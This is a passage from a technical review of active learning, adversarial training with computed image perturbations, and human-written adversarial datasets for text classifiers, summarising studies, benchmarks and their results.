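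Munjal and colleagues had also tested classes of unequal size and found no advantage over random selection. On their version of CIFAR-100, random selection led for the first two rounds and one method overtook it in the last. The difference may come from how each team created the imbalance. Munjal and colleagues describe making the initial labelled set unequal, whereas Lüth and colleagues made the whole training set unequal in their artificial example. Random selection will correct an unequal initial set if the pool still holds plenty of every class, but it will keep missing a class that is also rare in the pool.

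Medical imaging is one of the better cases for active learning because some conditions are rare, missing one can be serious, and only specialists can supply the labels. In *A Survey on Active Learning and Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning*, Budd, Robinson and Kainz (2019) list choosing which images to label as one of four areas they consider vital for deep learning in the clinic.

Models that had first learned from unlabelled images did better overall but gained less from active learning. Many projects now start from a pretrained model, so the expected saving is smaller. Lüth and colleagues also tuned each model on a validation set five times the size of the starting set, which reduces the saving further. For ten classes and 50 starting labels, that is 250 more labels.

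### Examples the model cannot learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, such as "what is on the shelf?". They tried eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. This held when the initial labelled set was anywhere from 5% to 50% of the pool, so a small initial set could not explain the result.

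To find the cause, the team trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave the correct answer to each question during training. For 25 to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. The team read 100 such questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture or to know what a symbol meant. Others needed several steps of reasoning, or were too vague to have a single correct answer.

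The acquisition functions kept selecting these questions. A model that cannot read is uncertain about every question that involves reading, and another hundred labels will not teach it to read. BALD should in principle avoid examples that no label can settle, but it assumes that the sampled models disagree because data is missing, and here they disagreed partly because they lacked the necessary abilities. Core-Set selected the questions because they looked different from those already labelled. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their number.

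When the researchers removed the half of the pool that the model found hardest to learn, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. The experiment supports their explanation, but a real project could not use this method, because deciding what to remove requires knowing the correct answer to every question.

Current models can read text in pictures, so some of these questions would no longer be impossible. The vague questions would still be hard to answer, since a better model cannot determine which of several objects on a shelf the questioner meant.

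### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later work has largely confirmed that no method is best in every setting. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) cite three earlier comparisons that recommended uncertainty sampling, each in a different form, and two that found other kinds of methods did better. In a replication of one large benchmark, more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random selection.

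The team then ran an experiment with over 4.6 million combinations of settings, using 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection strategies, six batch sizes and three types of model. It took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. They conclude that two studies with different settings will agree only by chance, and that results can depend surprisingly strongly on which software implementation of a strategy the researcher uses. Their models were small and fast to train, so the results are better evidence of how hard it is to compare methods than of the savings to expect with a large network.

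Kath and colleagues tested methods for choosing examples on sound, images, text and tables of numbers. A few methods clearly beat the rest on particular datasets, but most of the learning curves were too close to tell apart by eye. In one set of experiments with photographs, random selection needed fewer labels than the uncertainty method they tested. Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable gain over random selection on TikTok comments.

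*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) sets comparison with repeated random baselines as the minimum standard of evidence. It names three conditions under which selection methods may do no better than random selection: a cold start, large batches, and a pool that differs from the data on which the model will be used. A project team can check for these conditions before it begins, though it can't measure its saving in advance.

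### Stored labels hide part of the cost

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, such as the TikTok study, in which researchers already have the labels and reveal each one only when its example is chosen. They can repeat such an experiment dozens of times, but it treats every label as equally easy to get.

An uncertain comment may take longer to judge than a typical one. If a method needs a third fewer labels but each takes 50% longer, the labellers save no time. People may also make more mistakes on hard examples. A stored label may combine several people's votes, whereas a labeller in a live project gives one answer and may hesitate over it.

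Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed people who work on language processing. Those who had used active learning named hard labelling cases as the biggest obstacle, a difficulty that stored labels don't capture.

### Who uses active learning

The survey by Romberg and colleagues ran for six weeks from December 2024 and received 144 complete responses. Of the respondents, 63 (44%) had used active learning, and 33 described a project since 2020 in which people supplied the labels. In a similar survey in 2009, 20% of respondents had used active learning. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, and the newer one probably overstates adoption, because the team had emailed 601 people who had published papers on active learning. Most respondents worked in universities, and Europe was overrepresented.

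The 33 projects were simpler than a reader of the research literature might expect. Most used uncertainty sampling with a fairly small language model such as BERT, and only two used a model with over a billion parameters. Projects most often stopped because their budget had run out. Waiting for the model to retrain was less of a problem than in 2009, and more than half of the respondents would accept a one-day delay between rounds.

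Three obstacles have lasted since 2009:

- Active learning is complicated to set up. Among those who had never tried it, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected too much work to implement it.
- Nobody can reliably estimate the saving in advance, so a project may do all this work and end up no better off than with random selection.
- Labelling tools remain inadequate or hard to find. Only 17 of the 33 projects used a tool that supported active learning, and four of those had built their own.

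Even so, respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, and 67% found active learning effective. Of the 33 respondents, 28 would use it again. These are impressions rather than measured savings, because a team that labels its examples once can't know how a random selection would have performed. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, reviewed ways to estimate a model's performance during a live project without a separate evaluation set, and found none reliable.

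### The bias of a chosen training set

One reason is that the chosen examples do not represent the pool. If a filter selects the comments that are hardest for it to classify, its error rate on them will be higher than on ordinary comments. Training has the same problem because it lowers the average loss on the labelled examples, which is no longer an estimate of the loss on the whole pool.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to remove this bias by giving each example a weight. Suppose the pool holds $N$ examples and people label $M$ of them, one at a time. If the method chose the $m$-th example with probability $q_m$, its loss gets the weight

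$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

At that step, $N-m+1$ examples remain in the pool, so random selection would choose each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$, which makes the bracket zero and the weight 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, the first example chosen has a weight of about 0.19 if the method was ten times as likely as random selection to choose it, and about 1.90 if the method was half as likely. The weights reduce the influence of the kinds of example the method favours and increase the influence of those it tends to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted average equals the true average loss in expectation, as long as the model does not depend on the examples used to measure its loss.

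Correcting with weights works fully only if every example in the pool has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the highest scores gives the rest no chance. Developers can fix this by drawing examples at random with probabilities that rise with their scores, or by occasionally choosing an example completely at random. They also need to record the probabilities so they can compute the weights.

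For linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, training with the weights gave clearly better results. For neural networks, the results were slightly worse or about the same. The paper attributes this to a second bias. A large network partly memorises its training examples, so its loss is lower on them than on new ones. Active learning selects harder examples, which raises the training loss. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the model worse.

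The weights are more useful for testing a finished model, because it can no longer memorise the test examples. A team with little money for test labels could label the examples likely to have high loss and use the weights to estimate the average loss on the whole test pool. Without the weights, the team should draw its test set at random.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers of language models use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

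$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, so there is plenty to choose from. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out in their BALD paper that a choice between two items can be treated as a problem with two classes, which means that the acquisition functions for classifiers apply here too.

Plain uncertainty sampling would select the pair of answers with the closest scores. But two answers that say the same thing in slightly different words also have close scores, and the reward model learns very little from a person's choice between them. BALD can distinguish such pairs from those the sampled reward models disagree about. BALD's value is 0 when all the models score the two answers equally, and about 0.33 nats when two of four models score answer A higher by 2 and the other two score answer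 B higher by 2.

A related approach comes from the statistics of experimental design, and measures how precisely a comparison would determine the reward model's parameters. In the simplest case, answers differ in one feature, such as how much detail they give, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of it. If two answers differ by $d$ units and the predicted probability is $p$, the information in the comparison is

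$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

When the two answers are identical, $d$ is 0 and the choice between them gives no information, even though the model is as uncertain as it can be. The information is 0.20 for a difference of 1 and 0.44 for 2.4, but falls to 0.17 for 5, because the result is then nearly certain in advance. The best pair therefore differs by a moderate amount.

None of the audits described above included preference pairs, so their findings apply here only by analogy. Simulation is also harder, because a stored dataset with one labelled pair per prompt can show which prompts are worth labelling, but not which of the 28 pairs to show people. To test that, researchers have to pay for new comparisons or use another model as the labeller, in which case they measure how well the method learns that model's preferences. The random baseline should draw from the same prompts and generated answers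 as the chosen pairs, because otherwise a gain could come from better answers in the pool rather than from better selection.

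## Adversarial training with computed perturbations

Adversarial training with computed perturbations starts after people have labelled the examples that active learning selected. An algorithm alters each labelled example to raise the model's loss as much as it can. The model then trains on the altered example with the original label, so nobody has to write or label anything more. Most of this research uses images, because a program can change a pixel's brightness very slightly but can't change a word that way.

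### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear model multiplies three input numbers by the weights 2, −1 and 1 and adds the results, and a positive score means "cat". For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) the score is

$$2(0.3) - 1(0.1) + 1(0.2) = 0.7$$

An attacker may move each number by up to 0.2. The score falls most if the attacker lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. This gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) and lowers the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.8, to −0.1, so the model no longer outputs "cat". Of the eight ways to move all three numbers by exactly 0.2, only this one changes the decision, so random noise of the same size would usually do no harm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

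A model with the weights 2, 0 and 0 would give the original input a slightly lower score, 0.6. But an attacker could lower that score by only 0.4, to 0.2, so the answer would still be "cat". Adversarial training favours models like this, which rely on fewer or stronger signals and often do a little worse on unaltered inputs.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

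$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an example, $y$ for its label, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of these worst losses. In most studies $\mathcal{S}$ allows every pixel value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

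In a linear model the worst direction is the same everywhere, so one step finds it. In a deep network the direction changes as the input moves, so the attack takes several small steps. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted range around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
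3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, then train on the resulting image with the original label.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

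For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 with a limit of 8, so a pixel value of 100 could end anywhere between 92 and 108. With ten steps, the search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A single large step takes less computation, but the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained that way with a large limit had no robustness to PGD.

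An attack might still miss the worst perturbation. To check, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is nevertheless an upper bound, because someone may later find a stronger attack.

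Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean (unaltered) images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images. Results were much better on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The MNIST network reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under a single-step attack.

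### Does the label still fit the altered image?

The objective pairs the altered image $x+\delta$ with the label $y$, but the labeller who chose $y$ saw only $x$. Whoever sets $\varepsilon$ therefore assumes that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, training teaches the model wrong answers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ above 0.5 allows an attack to turn any image a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.7, which was possible only because it tested a single-step attack.

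A numerical limit also can't separate changes people care about from changes they would ignore. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One has faint noise throughout, and the other has a pineapple where the bird was. By a common measure of distance, both are equally far from the original, so a model that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple. The paper proves that a distance measure that always matched human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify an image correctly by finding the nearest labelled image.

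The team then tested how often permitted changes alter the label. For each of 100 random MNIST digits, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image, up to the limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

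| Limit per pixel | Changed label, computed | Changed label, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. Mądry and colleagues had used the same 0.3 limit, so under their objective a model must keep the old label for at least a fifth of digits even after a permitted change has turned them into something else. The true share is probably higher, since a better search would find more such changes.

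Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change within a limit of 0.4 could alter its correct prediction. The model's predictions matched the original labels on 96% of the computed images but matched people's labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when a change to the image changes the correct label. Training against larger perturbations made this problem worse.

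### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

The limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the MNIST limit, so one might expect perturbed images to keep their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with a model that reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the model had misclassified. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

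People classified about 64% of the difficult images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the difficulty of the original photographs does not explain all the errors.

The team classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four judges could identify the original class. In 39% of these, most judges gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

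Three judges from the research team are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. But the study shows that a model could score 100% on this benchmark only by giving some answers that people consider wrong. The problem may also grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

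The paper also fitted curves to more than 200 training runs to predict the effect of larger models and more data. Predicted robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the human estimate. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset. Its last column shows how much clean accuracy robust models lose on average, compared with ordinary training of exactly the same architecture.

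| Dataset | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, but the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The loss of accuracy on unperturbed images depends on which ordinary models are used for comparison. The best ordinary models of any architecture reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so a developer who could use one of them would lose between 6 and 21 points by choosing a model in the table instead. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary models from published sources, and differences in how those models were trained may account for part of the gap.

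Newer methods have slightly improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, each less than one percentage point above a 2025 method. A 2020 method in the same comparison had higher clean accuracy (85.50%) but only 37.20% robust accuracy, so a developer has to look at both numbers.

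Adversarial training may not be the only way to reach this level of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a model that never trained on attacked images. The model behaves partly at random, so the paper used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table. By 2021, stronger attacks had also broken most other kinds of defence, while adversarial training with PGD had remained effective.

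### Robust models still sort images differently from people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training makes a model's categories more like people's. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet models disagree, for example about whether it showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. Each of the four models tested matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

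The four models had to average 50% agreement with participants, because the two models compared on each image gave opposite answers and anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. In a fairer test, 17 other robust models that were not used to generate the images agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues had selected images that are hard for robust models, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

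Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied mainly in about ten. The network therefore classifies a vast range of images as cats that nobody would call cats, and any photograph is likely to be close to some of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones classified a narrower range of images as belonging to a class, but even the most robust included far more than people would.

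### How uncertain labels limit robustness

People also disagree about some images that nobody has attacked. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used this disagreement to estimate how robust a CIFAR-10 model could become. Their data came from CIFAR-10H, which records how many people chose each class for each of the 10,000 test images. If $\eta_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$, and $c$ is the dataset's official label, the uncertainty of an image is

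$$u = 1 - \eta_c + \max_{k \ne c} \eta_k$$

If 90% of people choose the official label "cat" and 10% choose "dog", $u$ is 0.2. An even split gives 1. If 20% choose the official label and 80% agree on another, $u$ is 1.6, and the official label is probably wrong.

The estimate comes from a geometric argument. Every model misclassifies some clean images, and an attack can succeed on any image within $\varepsilon$ of one of those errors. The highest possible robustness at a given error rate therefore depends on how few images lie near the errors. Earlier estimates allowed the errors to fall anywhere, including on easy images far from all others. With a clean error rate of at least 8%, they put the ceiling on robustness at about 90%.

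The images that robust models got wrong had an average human uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. When Zhang and Evans required the errors to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, the ceiling on robust accuracy fell to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%, so human uncertainty accounted for about a third of the gap between that model and the earlier ceiling.

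The 82% ceiling may be too low. It comes from an approximate search, and a better search could find errors with fewer images nearby, which would raise the ceiling. It also depends on future models misclassifying at least 8% of images, and on those images being similarly uncertain. But the top model in Bunzel's comparison already has a clean error rate of 6.4%.

A model could also decline to answer when an image is too uncertain. Leaving out the 2% of test images with uncertainty above 0.7 raised one model's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every excluded image. In practice, though, a model would have to identify these images without a panel of people. Zhang and Evans tried an automatic method for finding label errors, but the images it picked did not match those that people found uncertain. These results do not show whether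 training on people's uncertainty would affect robustness.

### Robust active learning

*Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) combines active learning with adversarial training. An acquisition function selects images, people label the clean versions, and the model trains on PGD-perturbed versions with those labels. The team compared random selection with ten acquisition functions on four image datasets, training 15,105 networks in all. As in most such studies, the experiments used stored labels instead of having people label the selected images.

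Models trained with active learning and ordinary training had almost no robustness, at most 0.2% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial training made them considerably more robust, but random selection produced the most robust final model in all six combinations of dataset and network. The table shows robust accuracy for three of these combinations and includes DRE, a new method described below.

| | MNIST, 5,000 labels | SVHN (house numbers), 10,000 labels | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18), 25,000 labels |
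|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 51.9% | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| BALD | 56.6% | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Random | 63.9% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| DRE | 67.7% | 29.8% | 38.7% |
| All training images labelled | 76.2% | 35.9% | 42.7% |

To find out why, Guo and colleagues measured how far each batch differed from the pool in its mix of certain and uncertain examples. Robustness tended to fall as this difference in entropy grew, with an average correlation of −0.65 on SVHN. A model also needs to resist attacks on images it classifies with certainty, and a function that selects only uncertain images supplies few of these.

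Their own function, DRE, keeps the mix of images representative of the pool. It computes the entropy of every image in the pool, sorts the images into 50 ranges, and draws at random from each range in proportion to its size. If 60% of the pool has very low entropy, so will about 60% of the batch. DRE, which is still mostly random selection, beat purely random selection in five of the six combinations, by a modest 1.1 to 3.8 points, and lost by 0.4 in the other.

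Random selection sometimes gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the function DFAL, which selects the images whose predictions flip under the smallest perturbation, reached 81.1% clean accuracy and 36.9% robust accuracy. Random selection reached 75.3% and 37.4%. Many developers would accept losing half a point of robust accuracy to gain almost six points of clean accuracy.

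Uncertain images may also have made poor training examples because their labels no longer fit after perturbation. An uncertain image may really resemble two classes, so a small perturbation could push it from one to the other while training keeps the original label. The MNIST experiments limited perturbations to 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that people changed their answer for a fifth of the digits at that limit. Showing people the perturbed versions of the selected images would reveal how often this happens.

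## Adversarial training on examples people write

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) points out that replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A program that alters text may therefore change the correct label without detecting it. Programs that attack text models have mostly made narrow changes, such as paraphrases, but people can write anything as long as other people agree on the correct label.

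### The collection loop

Many of these experiments use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. In one example, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name, and the statement is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model predicted that the passage neither implied nor contradicted it.

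Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a full version of the loop:

1. A writer receives a passage and writes a statement that either follows from it or does not.
2. A live model classifies the statement, and the writer sees the prediction immediately.
3. The writer earns a bonus if the model is wrong and the example passes the next step.
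4. At least three other people label the statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagree, two more people label it, and the team keeps it only if four of the five agree.
5. The team retrains the model on everything collected so far, and writers face the new version in the next round.

The check in step 4 is essential because writers get a bonus for disagreeing with the model, and they could earn it simply by giving a wrong answer when the model is right.

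Active learning can only choose from examples that already exist, and it tends to miss confident mistakes. A writer who can test new examples on the model can find these mistakes by trial and error. The fooling rate, which is the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and other people get right, roughly measures the model's robustness to human attack. It also depends on the writers' skill and patience, so rates from different projects are hard to compare.

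### Build it, Break it, Fix it

Dinan and colleagues took their method's name from contests in writing secure software. They began with a filter for offensive messages, trained on Wikipedia comments from the project that Wulczyn and colleagues had started. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that the filter would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly online conversation with a stranger. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point, but the points did not affect their pay. The workers themselves judged whether their messages were offensive.

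The team retrained the filter after every 1,000 messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. Writers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no filter to beat. About 18% of these contained swear words, against less than 3% of the adversarial messages in any round. Workers who had to beat the filter relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The table compares the original filter with versions that also trained on one of the two new collections. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 only if both are perfect.

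| Test messages | Original filter | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original filter scored zero because every adversarial message had to get past it. Adversarial training helped against new attacks of the same kind, but it lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by five points. Most of that loss came from false alarms. The share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%, while the share of offensive comments that the filter caught rose from 82% to 86%. Writers had looked only for offensive messages that the filter missed, not for harmless messages that it wrongly flagged.

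The team then let writers reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message, and their average score against the most robust filter rose from 1.6 to 2.89. Retraining had made the filter robust to attacks in single messages, but writers could now send replies that were offensive only in context. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless by itself but insults someone who has just said they love to read.

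### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the loop on a much larger scale and added a systematic check of the labels. Writers received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but fooled the model. They had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. When a statement fooled the model, two other people checked its label, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed success, and pay rose as the rounds became harder.

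The first round used the language model BERT. The next two rounds used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, and picked one at random for each try so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Statements collected | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
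| 2 | 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

The third round added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell further, to 6.9%.

Checking apparent errors becomes more important as models improve. In the first round, 183 of every 1,000 statements were confirmed errors and 114 were apparent errors that failed the check. In the second round, the figures were 81 and 85, so the share of apparent errors that failed the check rose from 38% to 51%. A team that skipped the check would be training on many wrong labels.

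Training on data from all three rounds, mixed with a large amount of ordinary data, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the third-round test from 22% to 44%. Guessing would give 33%. Accuracy on an ordinary test stayed at about 91%.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how particular people write. Nie and colleagues kept some writers out of the training set. Before training on the new data, RoBERTa scored about the same on these writers' statements as on the whole test, but afterwards it scored 49.7% on their statements and 53.7% overall.

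### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the loop into an open web platform. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Anyone could try to fool the current model, and other people checked the results. The team wanted a test that would keep getting harder, because models reached human scores on fixed benchmarks within a year or two but still failed on simple examples.

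For hate speech, the project trained and supported a small group of analysts instead of using crowd workers. Over four rounds they wrote 41,255 entries, 44% of which were confirmed to have caused model errors. For about half the entries after the first round, they also made a small edit that reversed the label, which gave the model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

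Kiela and colleagues answer several objections to their approach. Writers may concentrate on one weakness until the model forgets what it learned earlier, so the researchers recommend testing on every past round as well as on good fixed test sets. A dataset may also depend too heavily on the model that writers faced. Using several different models can reduce this dependence, but the researchers can offer no guarantee for models that do not exist yet.

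Adversarial examples are also expensive. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary datasets for the same task. The cost will tend to rise as models improve, because a better model takes longer to fool. Kiela and colleagues bet that each adversarial example is worth the extra money. That might be true for testing but not for training, and the platform's results could not show whether it was because the writers and passages differed between projects.

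### One round of adversarial questions

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed those differences by randomly assigning 741 crowd workers to write questions against BERT, against another model, ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each, marking the answers in the text. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Writers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The work took seven months and cost about $50,000.

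The team then built training sets of equal size. One held only questions that had fooled the model, another held a random sample of everything the same group had written, including failed attempts, and a third held ordinary questions. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each type. BERT was the model the question writers had tried to fool.

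| Test | Ordinary questions | Random sample of adversarial attempts | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, written against BERT | 20.0% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers, collected adversarially) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| NewsQA (news) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

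Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on others. When the team trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets. The differences were smaller when the new questions were added to an existing training set of 23,100, and adversarial data then did about as well as ordinary data on more of the tests.

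The failed attempts were also useful, since models trained on a random sample of adversarial questions typically beat those trained only on the successes. Label errors could be one reason. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question labelled with a wrong answer is very likely to look like a model error, so wrong answers were probably more common among the successes.

The other reason is that writers had learned to avoid questions BERT could answer. In comparable samples, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial attempts and 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT seems to have been good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. A model trained on the resulting questions saw relatively few of the plain questions that make up most of the outside datasets.

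### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues thought one round was too few. If the model keeps improving, writers have to abandon each trick once it stops working, and over many rounds the examples should cover more of the task. Testing this at full scale would take years, so they shrank the task to ten paragraphs of science, biography, history and fiction from old books, and reduced the labels to two, "follows" and "does not follow".

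They ran 20 rounds, each taking about a day, with 550 statements per round in each of three conditions:

- With no model, people wrote statements in the ordinary way.
- With a static model, writers faced the same model throughout.
- With a dynamic model, the team retrained the model after every round.

Each writer took part in only one condition. For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs without using a model, and the team removed 21 with unclear labels.

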